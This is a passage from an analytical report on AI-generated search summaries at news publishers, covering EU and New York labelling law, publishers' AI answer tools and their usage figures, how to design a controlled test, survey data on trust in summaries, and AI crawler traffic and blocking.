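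The decision does not bind American courts, and German law lets people stop a false statement without proving fault. But the court's reasoning about whose words a summary contains fits the Times even better than Google, because the Times summarizes its own articles rather than other people's pages.

### The EU's disclosure duty

Labelling is a separate question from liability, since even a correct summary may need a label. The clearest rule is in the European Union, where Article 50(4) of the AI Act covers organizations that use AI to generate text and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that AI generated the text. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment that the EU adopted that summer postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date.

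The Act also covers organizations outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, so an American newspaper is not automatically exempt. The Times has not disclosed whether anyone in the test group was in Europe. The test was probably already running when the duty took effect, or began soon after. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

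The duty does not apply to text that has undergone "human review or editorial control", provided that a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The summaries that Times editors draft with Echo and then edit would easily qualify. The Times could accept editorial responsibility for the summaries on its search page, but it would still have to show that they had undergone review or control.

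The Times could argue, as it could about its own principles, that overseeing the system is enough. The wording makes that difficult, because the exception covers only content that has itself been reviewed, and nobody had reviewed the Marlow summary before it appeared. The better reading is that an unreviewed summary about a bribery case needs a label. It is less certain whether a summary answering a search for a pie recipe concerns a matter of public interest, or whether text generated for one visitor is "published" to inform the public. A newspaper can avoid both questions by labeling every summary, which takes almost no effort.

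### New York's FAIR News Act

New York may soon have its own labelling rule. The state legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026, by 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, according to Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) covers news content available in the state that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". Publishers would have to put a conspicuous notice at the top of the page. The state attorney general could seek a court order against violations, and a court could impose penalties of $1,000 for the first offense and $5,000 for each later one.

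The original New York bill would have ended the search test in its current form, because it required a human worker with the power to approve, reject or change AI content to review that content before publication. It also restricted the use of AI to replace staff. Legislators removed both provisions, and the version they passed requires only labelling.

The bill's word "substantially" is a real problem for articles but not for the search page, where a model writes the whole summary. Critics object that nobody knows what the word means. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, asks in Ethics and Journalism's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) whether polishing grammar or using AI for research would count. Calling search a product feature would not exempt the Times, since the bill applies to publications that provide news,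 including websites, regardless of which department runs a page.

The bill's exemption for content that is eligible for copyright registration is harder to apply. The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author, and it concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the output. An unreviewed summary would therefore probably need a label. But a summary that reuses long phrases from an article contains a journalist's expression, and the results page around it includes excerpts that journalists wrote. The bill does not specify whether "content" means the summary or the whole page. R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion article from a think tank that opposes the bill, points out that officials decide questions of human authorship case by case.

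The exemption also encourages editing, because an AI summary no longer needs a label once an editor has rewritten enough of it to make it copyrightable. The EU's exception is similar, but a summary could qualify there even if an editor approved it without changing a word.

Penalties are just as hard to predict. The Times would owe at most $1,000 if a court treated an unlabeled search feature as one offense, but it could owe $4,996,000 for 1,000 summaries if the court counted each one separately.

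Supporters include the NewsGuild. Its president, Jon Schleuss, made the same complaint to Ethics and Journalism about newsrooms' AI guidelines in general that Luttrell makes about the Times's. But a label would not meet the Times Guild's demand for human oversight, because the Times could keep publishing unreviewed summaries as long as it labelled them.

Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights, argues that the bill violates the First Amendment. Governments can require some disclosures in advertising, but news has much stronger protection. He also objects to court orders that could halt publication. The bill's preamble strengthens his argument because it declares a government interest in "the preservation of human news work", which makes the label look less like neutral information for readers. The bill is probably easiest to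 defend where it requires a short factual notice on text that no person wrote, but it covers much more than that.

Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill. It was one of 388 bills awaiting her decision on 4 November, according to *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), a list from NYPIRG, a public interest group that urged her to approve it. If she signed it on the last day, it would take effect on 1 March 2027.

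On 20 November Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. It covered anyone who owned, operated or licensed such a system (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). It would therefore probably have applied to the Times's search page, and it had no copyright exemption for the Times to invoke. Hochul objected that the bill treated all generative AI alike, including systems for artistic work, and might raise constitutional problems. The FAIR News Act is narrower because it covers only news media, but the constitutional objection is strongest against rules for news media.

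## What happened when other publishers offered AI answers on their sites?

Readers have asked AI tools on other publishers' sites tens of millions of questions, and some of those publishers report that the tools lead people to more articles. Forbes, the Financial Times, Snopes, The Washington Post and USA Today all had such a tool before the Times began its test. None appears to have published an error rate or a controlled comparison of readers with and without the tool.

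### Five tools compared

| Tool | Launch | What it searches | Who can use it | Labels and limits | Running in 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adelaide (Forbes) | October 2023 | Forbes articles | Forbes readers | Unknown | Apparently, in April |
| Ask FT (Financial Times) | Trial in March 2024, full release in April 2025 | FT articles since 2004 | Business subscribers | Disclaimer on answers; admits when it has too little material | Unclear |
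| FactBot (Snopes, a fact-checking site) | 2024 | Snopes articles | Anyone, with a daily limit for people without a free account | Declines when it has too little material | Unclear |
| Ask The Post AI (Washington Post) | November 2024 | Post articles since 2016 | Anyone, at launch | Asks users to check the articles; declines if no article is relevant enough | Apparently, in August |
| DeeperDive (USA Today) | September 2025 | USA Today's archive | Any visitor | AI label; ads beside answers | Yes, in April |

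Some of this information is old. Digiday's *Publishers give on-site search a long-needed upgrade*, which covers Adelaide and the Ask FT trial, dates from spring 2024 and doesn't show how the tools perform now. The latest detailed accounts of Ask FT are from 2025. Forbes has released the least information. In December 2023 it described early signs as positive but gave no figures. Digiday's *Taboola's next act* still listed Adelaide as an example in about April 2026.

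The Post began with a narrower tool than the Times did. Its first version, Climate Answers, drew only on the paper's climate coverage, as Langsner describes. The full chatbot needed no subscription at launch, according to NetChoice's *The Washington Post’s AI bot answers your questions now*. The chatbot answers only if it finds an article that passes a relevance threshold, so it may give no answer even when the Post has covered the subject. In an explanation reproduced in Price's *Experimental Research Tools* (2024), the Post says that all the information comes from its published work but that the AI may misinterpret that work. In May 2026 the Post was still experimenting with conversational news, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026), and Tani wrote about the chatbot in the present tense in August.

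DeeperDive comes from Taboola, an advertising company best known for the rows of suggested stories under news articles. In *The GenAI Answer Engine Built for Publishers*, Taboola promises answers "rooted exclusively in your verified journalism". But *AI answer engine drives more effective advertising at Reach and Independent* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that publishers can also add outside material, such as police press releases. The newspaper's settings therefore determine whether an answer draws only on its own reporting.

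USA Today kept its ordinary site search for people who want something specific and offers DeeperDive separately. In September 2024, between the Ask FT trial and the full release, the Financial Times improved its ordinary search by combining keywords with embeddings. These two publishers kept ordinary search separate from AI answers, while The New York Times put both on one page.

On 11 August 2026, twelve days before Semafor's story, the New York Post's parent company announced Hamilton, a free service with a chatbot and personalized news digests. The company aims to help readers discover more of its content, according to Axios' *New York Post launches "Hamilton" AI chatbot* (2026). Hamilton is too recent to have useful results.

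### How much readers use them

Almost all the published results are company statements. Some are simple counts, which are probably accurate because a publisher can read them from its own records. USA Today's visitors asked more than 3 million questions in about the first six weeks and more than 25 million by April 2026. The head of the Washington Post's technology arm told a conference that Ask The Post AI had received "tens of millions" of queries by October 2025 (Brooker, 2025, *Washington Post's chatbot has received 'tens of millions' of queries*).

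Adam Singolda, Taboola's chief executive, told Digiday that fewer than 1% of visitors used DeeperDive until it began suggesting questions based on their browsing history. Usage then rose to between 15% and 20%, so high usage does not mean that many readers arrived with a question.

Suggested questions also explain why Nursing Times, a British trade magazine, answered more questions a month with its AI tool than the Financial Times did with Ask FT. In *Ask AMO*, an article from about mid-2025, McMahon reports that Ask FT had answered 56,000 questions since its trial began, or just under 4,000 a month, while Nursing Times was answering 10,000 to 15,000 a month. But 80% to 90% of the Nursing Times questions were suggestions that readers clicked, so readers wrote only about 1,000 to 3,000 a month themselves. Ask FT offered no sample questions, and only a trial group could use it before April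 2025. Readers therefore probably wrote more questions a month for Ask FT than for the Nursing Times tool.

The Times's search page shows visitors a summary without their asking for one, so a count of summaries would mostly measure how often people search, which may not be very often. One news publisher told Digiday in 2024 that AI site search was a "low risk, low impact" way to test AI because few of its readers used site search.

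Readers' questions can be useful to a newsroom even when the AI's answers are poor. Snopes planned to use the most frequent topics as story ideas, according to TechRadar's *This AI bot will check for you if Bigfoot is real*, and the Post found angles its journalists had not considered. A publisher can learn some of this from an ordinary search log, though people reveal more in a full question than in two keywords.

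There is much less evidence on quality. In the early Ask FT trial, which was open to 500 people, testers rated more than 75% of answers useful. This doesn't measure accuracy, because people can find a wrong answer useful if they don't know it is wrong. The Financial Times later tried a newer model that gave slightly better answers, but kept the old one because the new one was significantly slower. *Ask FT*, by the company's consulting arm, FT Strategies, describes the team as putting credibility and quality ahead of speed. The team may have set a minimum standard and then chosen the faster model that met it, but it still gave up some quality to save time, even in a tool for professional researchers.

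Taboola says about half of the questions DeeperDive receives concern the last 24 hours of news, entertainment and sports. AI answers are more likely to be wrong about breaking news, so an error rate for DeeperDive would be especially useful.

### Do the answers lead readers to articles?

Nick Fallon, who runs the Financial Times's business subscriptions, called Ask FT "a net positive driver of page views" but gave no figure. Nursing Times reported that 5% to 6% of visits to its tool led to a click. Singolda told Digiday that more than 10% of DeeperDive users click on another article, while on its product page Taboola claims a 21% click-through rate "from every AI answer". The figure for users would normally be higher than the figure for answers, because someone who asks several questions has several chances to click. The numbers may come from different dates or publishers, and Taboola does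 not explain how it calculated either.

Taboola also told Press Gazette that people who use DeeperDive are 20% more likely to read another article. Singolda described such a person as effectively a "super user", which suggests that keen readers may both ask more questions and read more articles. That is a simpler explanation than an effect of the tool.

Suppose a site has 200 keen readers and 800 casual readers. On any visit, 60% of the keen readers and 30% of the casual readers open another article. The site adds a tool that has no effect on anyone, and 60 keen readers and 90 casual readers try it.

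| Group | Keen readers | Casual readers | Opened another article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the tool | 60 | 90 | 63 of 150 (42%) |
| Did not use it | 140 | 710 | 297 of 850 (35%) |

DeeperDive's users could be 20% more likely to open another article even if the tool had no effect, so Taboola's figure can't show whether it increases reading. The same problem applies to an executive's remark to Digiday in 2024 that few subscribers used their company's new chatbot, but that those who did clicked through at a "really, really high" rate.

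The Nursing Times tool had given about 200,000 answers, and about 200 people had subscribed through its links, or about one per 1,000 answers. Some of them would presumably have subscribed without the tool.

Comparing results before and after a launch does not solve the problem. Gizmodo's *Jeff Bezos’s Washington Post Launches an AI Product After Losing 250K Subscribers* recounts that the Post released its chatbot just after more than 250,000 subscribers cancelled because its owner, Jeff Bezos, had stopped the paper from endorsing a candidate in the 2024 election. Comparing subscriptions before and after the release would mostly have measured those cancellations.

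### Why fewer clicks are hard to interpret

When a reader sees a search summary and leaves without opening an article, the site records one search and no click, whether or not the summary helped. In the invented harbor tunnel example, a driver who wanted the price and saw "$9" got the answer, although the newspaper may have lost an article view. A resident who wanted to know why the toll had gone up may have found the summary useless and given up. A driver who saw the outdated "$6" left satisfied but misinformed.

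More clicks can be a bad sign too, because a reader may open four articles when the first three did not help. More questions can be a bad sign for the same reason. Jason Clampet of the travel publication Skift was pleased to see users ask "five Airbnb questions in a row". They may well have been exploring the subject, but they may also have kept asking because the first four answers were poor.

How much revenue a publisher loses from a lost click depends on how it makes money. In two of its three business packages, the Financial Times charges for "core readers", who read nine or more articles in 30 days. If summaries answered enough of a subscriber's questions that they opened eight articles instead of nine, the FT could lose a chargeable reader while serving that person better. Fallon reported that Ask FT was instead producing more core readers, which would be good evidence for the tool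 if it came from a controlled comparison.

USA Today gets a share of the revenue from ads beside DeeperDive's answers, so it can earn money even when readers don't click through to an article. Kara Chiles, who manages its products, does not use click-through as a main measure of success and looks instead at how many questions people ask and on what subjects. Arc XP, the Post's technology arm, now sells other publishers a tool that can limit free answers the way a paywall limits free articles, according to its paper *Publishers Are Losing Their Readers to AI* (2026). Publishers that charge for answers have less reason to care whether anyone opens the article, so their measures of success may not suit a paper that wants people to read its journalism.

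### What a good test would compare

The Times could measure how its summaries affect visitors by randomly assigning them to different versions of the search page. Random assignment spreads keen and casual readers evenly, so a later difference between large groups is probably due to the page. Each person should keep the same version throughout, because seeing summaries once might change how they search later.

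Two groups would be enough if both got the new search results and only one got summaries. Comparing the complete new page with the old one would mix the effect of the summaries with the effect of better search. A third group with the old page would show the effect of the better search alone.

| Result | How to measure it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful searches | Ask a sample of people in each group whether they found what they wanted, and count repeated searches | People can be satisfied with a wrong answer |
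| Articles opened | Count articles per person over several weeks | A lower number may mean quicker answers |
| Return visits | Count how many people come back, and how many search again | Big news events bring people back anyway |
| Subscriptions kept | Compare cancellations after several months | Needs large groups and a long wait |
| Errors | Check a sample of summaries, and give volunteers in each group questions with known answers | Volunteers may read more carefully than usual |

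The volunteers matter because people using ordinary search make mistakes too. Someone with only a list of links can open the 2019 article and believe the toll is $6. A fair test compares how many people in each group end up with a wrong answer, and the group with summaries might do better or worse.

The analysis should include everyone in each group who searched, whether or not they read the summary. If the Times counted only people who read summaries, it would again be comparing keen readers with casual ones.

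Some of these results need a lot of people. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the usual rate and d is the difference the test should detect. A group of this size gives about an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 40% of searchers normally open an article, detecting a change of 2 percentage points takes about 9,600 people per group. If 95% of subscribers normally stay for three months, detecting a change of half a percentage point takes about 30,400 per group. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a publisher could learn from a brief trial whether people click less and still learn almost nothing about cancellations.

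A test also has to run long enough for the novelty to wear off. Robin Booth, whose company publishes Nursing Times, had feared that readers would try the tool and then return to their old habits, but found that use stayed steady. DeeperDive had the opposite problem of a weak start, with first-day engagement that Singolda called "horrible."

USA Today tried DeeperDive on about 1% of its audience, and Chiles said the revenue and engagement in that trial led the company to release it across the site. The company has not published a comparison with the other 99%. The Financial Times has reported longer-term results for a different AI system, the one behind its paywall. Digiday reported that expected lifetime value rose by 7% to 10% among the customer groups exposed to that system, but the Financial Times would not disclose how many readers that covered.

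The Times may already be running a test like this, since companies often test new features on a small random share of visitors. Its spokesperson did not mention one in remarks to Semafor.

### What surveys find about use and trust

Most surveys ask about search engines and chatbots, not about tools on publishers' own sites. On 24–30 August 2026, the Pew Research Center asked American adults how often they "come across AI summaries in search results". *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% answered often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. The summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them. Pew surveyed 5,166 people, according to Plainspoke's newsletter *Tuesday, December 8, 2026* (2026). Among adults under 30, 76% said they saw summaries often, compared with 33% of those aged 65 and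 over.

Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that in February 2026, 60% of people said they "ever read" the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure. In August, 83% said they came across summaries at least rarely. Because the surveys were six months apart, the gap between 60% and 83% is only a rough sign of how many people see summaries but don't read them.

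More people find the summaries useful than trust them. Plainspoke reports that of those who had seen them by August 2026, 76% called them at least somewhat useful and 58% had at least some trust in them. So at least 18% found them useful without even some trust in them, perhaps because they used them to decide what to read next. A year earlier, according to the Pew Research Center, the figures were 72% and 53%, and only 6% trusted the summaries a lot.

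Far fewer people get news from chatbots, with 15% doing so at least sometimes in the August 2026 survey, up from 9% in 2025. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 57% of those who ever do said they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. This figure doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong, because people can report only the mistakes they notice, and just 29% of these users told Pew it was easy to tell what was true.

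According to Arc XP's announcement, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 4% of chatbot users always or often click through to the original news sources, compared with 19% from search. Arc XP sells a product meant to fix this problem, and its announcement doesn't include the exact question or the number of people who answered it.

*Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports that Pew analyzed Americans' Google searches from March 2025, rather than relying on what people remembered doing, and found that they were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared. But Google decided which searches got a summary, and some of those may have been simple questions that would have led to fewer clicks anyway.

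A newspaper's own readers might behave differently. FT Strategies reports that Ask FT's users tend to check the sources instead of simply trusting the answers. Most of them work in fields such as finance, consulting and law, where they may have to defend a figure to a client. Someone searching the Times for an old article or a toll price has less reason to check.

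## Is the open web dividing between human readers and AI crawlers?

On 27 August 2026, four days after Semafor reported the Times test, the trade publication Digiday sent its members a *Media Briefing* on the open web, meaning sites that anyone can reach by a link or a search engine. The briefing argued that "the web is splitting into two audiences" because human visitors are getting harder to attract while AI crawlers, programs that fetch web pages for AI companies, take in more of what publishers produce.

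The Times test appears further down the same briefing, in a list of news from other outlets. Digiday did not argue that the split caused the test or that the test was an example of it. The connection is loose at best, because the Times's search page serves people already on the site, while the thesis is about who reaches the site and how.

The idea also predates the briefing. Quartz's *The AI era means the internet is splitting in two* made much the same argument when ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users.

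### What crawlers do, and what publishers got in return

Search engines have crawled the web since the 1990s. Google's crawler, Googlebot, copies pages into an index, and Google then shows people links to them. Publishers welcomed this because the links brought referral traffic (visits through links on other services). Those visitors saw ads, and some subscribed.

An AI answer can break this exchange. In the harbor tunnel example, a driver who sees "$9" at the top of Google's results may never visit the newspaper that supplied the price.

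Crawlers differ in how likely they are to send visitors back to the sites they crawl. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, sorts crawlers by the purpose their operators declare. The shares below come from *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (Elbeyoglu, 2026), which uses Cloudflare's data.

| Purpose | What the crawler does | Examples | Share of AI crawler requests, October 2026 |
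| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Collects text for building AI models | GPTBot (OpenAI), ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 43.6% |
| Mixed use | Collects pages for a search index and for AI with one crawler | Googlebot, Bingbot (Microsoft) | 39.3% |
| Search | Finds pages that an AI search tool can use in its answers | OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI), PerplexityBot | 11.6% |
| Fetching for a user | Opens a page because somebody has just asked a question | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User | 3.9% |

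Operators had declared no purpose for the remaining 1.5%.

A publisher states which crawlers it permits in robots.txt, a plain text file on its site. Two lines are enough to tell OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from every page:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Crawlers can ignore the file, and Cloudflare writes that training crawlers often do, so some publishers also block crawlers at the server. In October 2026 sites answered 17.1% of AI crawler requests with a "forbidden" code, up from 9.6% in July, according to Elbeyoglu. Part of that rise came from six countries whose data began rising and falling together in September, probably because of a single large source of traffic. Without those countries, the rate still rose from 9.2% to 13.3%.

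Publishers block AI companies' crawlers far more often than Google's. Of 4,409 robots.txt files that Cloudflare scanned in November 2026, 549 blocked GPTBot completely and only 15 blocked Googlebot completely, because a site that blocks Googlebot risks disappearing from Google Search. Sites can use a separate robots.txt label, Google-Extended, to refuse AI training by Google, but it does not keep their pages out of the AI summaries in Google's search results. They also see the same Googlebot whatever the purpose of its visit.

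Publishers wanted an American court to order Google to give them more control. In September 2025, federal judge Amit Mehta declined, noting that no publisher had testified (Radsch, 2026, *No Cure Without Evidence?*). Some kind of opt-out from Google's AI search features existed by November 2026, when *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) described a site that had used one.

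### Cloudflare's figures

*Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare blog post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, contains the most quoted numbers on AI crawling. Training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Mixed-use crawlers made up more than 36%. Google supplied about 88% of referral traffic, and more than half of all internet traffic was "non-human".

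Cloudflare sells publishers tools for monitoring and blocking crawlers, so it benefits when publishers worry about them. But it also sees an unusually wide range of web traffic, and nobody outside the AI companies has clearly better data. The problem with Cloudflare's numbers is mostly what they measure.

The jump from 22% to 52% depends on Cloudflare's crawler labels, which it has changed. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) retrieved data for the same four weeks of May and June three times. Training's share was 52.3% in the original data, 45.9% in the data retrieved in August and 51.2% in the data retrieved in October. Under the October labels, training's share rose from 33% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% a year later. That is still a big increase, but much smaller than the one in Cloudflare's post.

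The shift toward training has also partly reversed. Training's share of AI crawler requests fell to 44% in September, while the share for AI search rose from 2.6% in January to 10.5%. These shares can't show whether training crawlers fetched fewer pages or other crawlers fetched more. In the third quarter, news sites received a smaller share of their AI crawler requests from training crawlers than the average site did (41%), and a larger share from mixed-use crawlers (48%).

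Most bots have nothing to do with AI, so the claim about non-human traffic is easy to misread. PPC Land reports that in 2025, people made 43.5% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network and non-AI bots made 47.9%. Cloudflare (2025) attributes another 4.5% to Googlebot and 4.2% to other AI bots. People were already a minority on this measure a year before Weiss and colleagues described non-human traffic as passing half for the first time.

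When all requests are counted, people are still the majority, at 60.7% in October 2026, Elbeyoglu found. This is probably because a person's browser requests the page and then dozens of images and scripts, each counted as a request, while AI crawlers mostly fetch the page alone.

Requests, visits and readers are different units, so crawlers can make up a growing share of a site's requests without the site losing readers. Suppose people open 10,000 pages on a newspaper's site every month. If crawlers fetch 10,000 pages one month and 30,000 the next, their share of requests rises from 50% to 75%.

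Cloudflare also publishes the number of pages each company crawls for every visitor it refers. In the third quarter of 2026 this was about 5 for Google, 309 for OpenAI, 988 for Anthropic and 1,083 for Perplexity, according to TechnologyChecker. The gap between Google and the AI companies is too large to be an artifact, but the individual numbers are unstable. A quarter earlier, Anthropic's was 5,143 and Perplexity's was 153. Training crawlers cannot refer readers, as PPC Land points out, so a company's ratio depends heavily on how much training data it is collecting.

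Google's 88% is a share of referrals, so it leaves out people who type in a newspaper's address or open its app. The share can also stay high while Google sends fewer people, if other services send fewer too.

### What happened to publishers' traffic

Chartbeat's software counts page views on thousands of sites, and page views are a closer measure of readership than crawler requests. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* reports that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, and those from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, fell 15%. Referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled, but chatbots together supplied less than 1% of page view referrals.

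Yet average weekly page views fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considers normal for a year without a major election. Both figures can be true because search is only one source of readers. If Google Search had hypothetically supplied 18% of page views, a 34% drop in that traffic would have lowered the total by about 6%.

Direct visits and clicks between pages on the same site partly offset the loss. That helps publishers, but it also means that Chartbeat's total page views can hide a shrinking audience. A loyal reader who opens six articles instead of four makes up for two lost visitors from Google who would have opened one each.

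The losses were also uneven. Over two years, search referrals fell 60% for publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for those with more than 100,000. The Times gets far more than 100,000. Some large companies lost much more than the average for their group. Digiday reports that People Inc., which publishes *People* magazine, lost 40% of its Google search traffic in a year. *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) describes a similar drop.

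AI is not the only possible cause of the fall in search traffic to news sites. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but Google did not launch its AI summaries across the United States until May 2024. Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) found that search referrals to 30 large news sites, including the Times's, were broadly stable before May 2024 and fell afterwards. The ranking change fits that timing almost as well as the AI summaries do.

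### What AI summaries do to clicks

In an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) paid 1,065 American adults to keep a desktop browser extension installed for two weeks in early 2026. For a random 374 of them, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the links up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The extension sent every search by the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, but so many of them quit or found ways around it that their results are only suggestive.

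Radsch reports that, in the latest figures, AI Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches. On those searches, they cut clicks to outside sites by 40%, from 0.62 to 0.37 per search. The share of searches with no click to an outside site rose from 54% to 73%.

Searches that would not have triggered an overview provide a check on the comparison. The extension changed nothing on those searches, and the two groups clicked about equally often. When the researchers later switched the groups, the effect reversed. The effect was limited to overviews at the top of the page, and people clicked just as much with an overview lower down as they did without one.

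The 40% fall in clicks applies only to searches with an overview. Out of 100 searches, the 41 with overviews produce about 15 clicks instead of 25. The other 59, at roughly 0.63 clicks each, produce about 37 either way. The total falls from about 62 clicks to 52, or 16%. This rough calculation covers only desktop searches and includes all websites, not just news. Still, it suggests that AI Overviews had a large effect but may not explain the whole 34% fall in Chartbeat's data, especially since Google was already showing them when that year began.

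Links inside the overviews did little to make up the loss. In an article on their revised results, Agarwal and Sen reported that these links accounted for about 8% of clicks.

The evidence that AI overviews reduce clicks to publishers is stronger than the evidence that they don't help users. Radsch, who directs a center at the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, stresses that people reported no better search experience with overviews than without them. But more than 95% of participants either noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure, and a survey after two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search.

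Two other studies suggest the same pattern. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that in the Pew browsing data from March 2025, people clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. This comparison doesn't show that overviews caused the difference. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

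Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied Wikipedia, where the same article often exists in several languages. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in 2024 but not in Germany or France. Search traffic to English articles fell by about 5% relative to the German and French versions, a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month.

That is much smaller than 40%, but it is an average that includes readers who never saw an overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss had happened there, American search traffic would have fallen by 12% to 14%, close to the 16% above. The match may be partly coincidence, because Google showed overviews less widely in 2024 and had begun adding other countries. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports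 that Google disputes the study's measure of referrals.

### Google's reply

Google says it still sends websites many visitors. Writing as head of Google Search, Reid (2025) said in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that the company sends "billions of clicks to the web every day". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports that Nick Fox of Google repeated this in July 2026 and added that the company's AI features alone send billions of clicks a week.

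Both statements can be true while publishers lose traffic. If clicks fell from nine billion a day to six billion, the total would still be in the billions, and it includes clicks to shops, forums and every other kind of site. Clicks through AI features may not be additional either, because some of those people would otherwise have clicked an ordinary link.

Google could still be right about the total if AI led people to search more. Agarwal and Sen found no change in the number of searches, though two weeks may be too short for habits to change. They also tested Google's claim that the remaining clicks are more valuable. People who reached a site stayed about as long, and left immediately about as often, with or without overviews.

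Publishers can't check Google's figures against their own. Since June 2026, Google has shown sites how often they appear in its AI features but not how many people click, according to TechWyse's *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks*. The site in Southern's article had to leave those features to estimate their share of its Google clicks, which it put at 21%. The net loss was probably smaller, because the site's ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it left, and one site's result is weak evidence about others.

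### What happened to newspapers that blocked AI crawlers

If publishers gained nothing from AI crawlers, blocking them should do publishers no harm. Zhao and Berman tested this on the same 30 news sites, using archived copies of robots.txt to find the week in which each site first blocked an AI crawler. About three-quarters did so at some point, starting in mid-2023. The main analysis stops before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, to separate the effect of blocking from the effect of the launch.

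The study uses staggered difference-in-differences, which compares each site's change in traffic after it blocks with the change over the same weeks at sites that have not blocked. Suppose a newspaper's weekly visits fall from 100,000 to 90,000 after it blocks, while visits to the others fall from 100,000 to 97,000. The newspaper has about 7% fewer visits than if it had followed the others (90 / 97 = 0.93). The method works only if traffic at the sites would have moved in parallel without blocking. It did so in the weeks before blocking, which supports this assumption but does not prove it.

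The study measured traffic in three ways. The original estimates are in logarithms, converted here to percentages.

| Source of traffic data | Change in the six weeks after blocking | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimilarWeb, estimated visits | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush, estimated visits | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore, a panel of American households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

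The Comscore row matters most because it records only people's browsing, so the loss of bot traffic can't lower it. Its estimate is close to the others, but the interval includes zero. Another method applied to the same panel put the fall at only about 2%. Randomly assigned fake blocking dates did not reproduce the effect, so coincidental timing is unlikely to explain all of it.

Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots named the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. I doubt this explains a 7% drop within six weeks. Chatbots sent very little traffic at the time, and editing robots.txt does not remove what a model has already learned from a newspaper's articles.

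The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and the study found no effect at smaller news sites. A publisher deciding today should treat the study as a warning that blocking may reduce visits, but shouldn't use it to estimate how many would be lost. AI search tools were still minor in early 2024, so blocking a search crawler now could matter more than blocking a training crawler did then. Some publishers may also accept fewer visits to strengthen their position in licensing talks.

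### Are crawlers a second audience?

Some publishers already treat AI crawlers as an audience. Digiday reports that USA Today's owner is testing new formats to make its articles easier for AI systems to use, and that Forbes is studying what crawlers prioritize. Parts of the web are also dividing in a literal sense. Quartz described companies building two versions of their websites, a rich one for people and a plain one for bots.

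A training crawler doesn't read the news, look at ads or renew a subscription. But when a crawler fetches a page to answer a user's question, a person is reading the publisher's work indirectly. Sites reject these requests more often than any other kind. In October, excluding the six unusual countries, they rejected 35% of them, compared with 18% of requests from training crawlers. Some of the rejected requests may have come from impostors using a known crawler's name, but publishers are probably also turning away a few potential readers.

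There is good evidence that Google Search sends publishers fewer readers than it used to, partly because of AI summaries. There is also good evidence that training crawlers make up a larger share of AI crawling than in early 2025. But the evidence doesn't show that people are abandoning publishers' sites as a whole. Growth in bot traffic can't show this, because a crawler's request doesn't replace a reader's visit.

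The "two audiences" are mostly the same people, but more of them now get a publisher's reporting from a page that belongs to someone else. That change is real, though the name is misleading. Small publishers have the most to fear, since they lost the largest share of their search traffic and have fewer readers who would look for them by name. Jon Roberts, the chief innovation officer of People Inc., told Digiday that the open web "is not dead, but it's getting smaller", which fits the search data better than the idea of a split.

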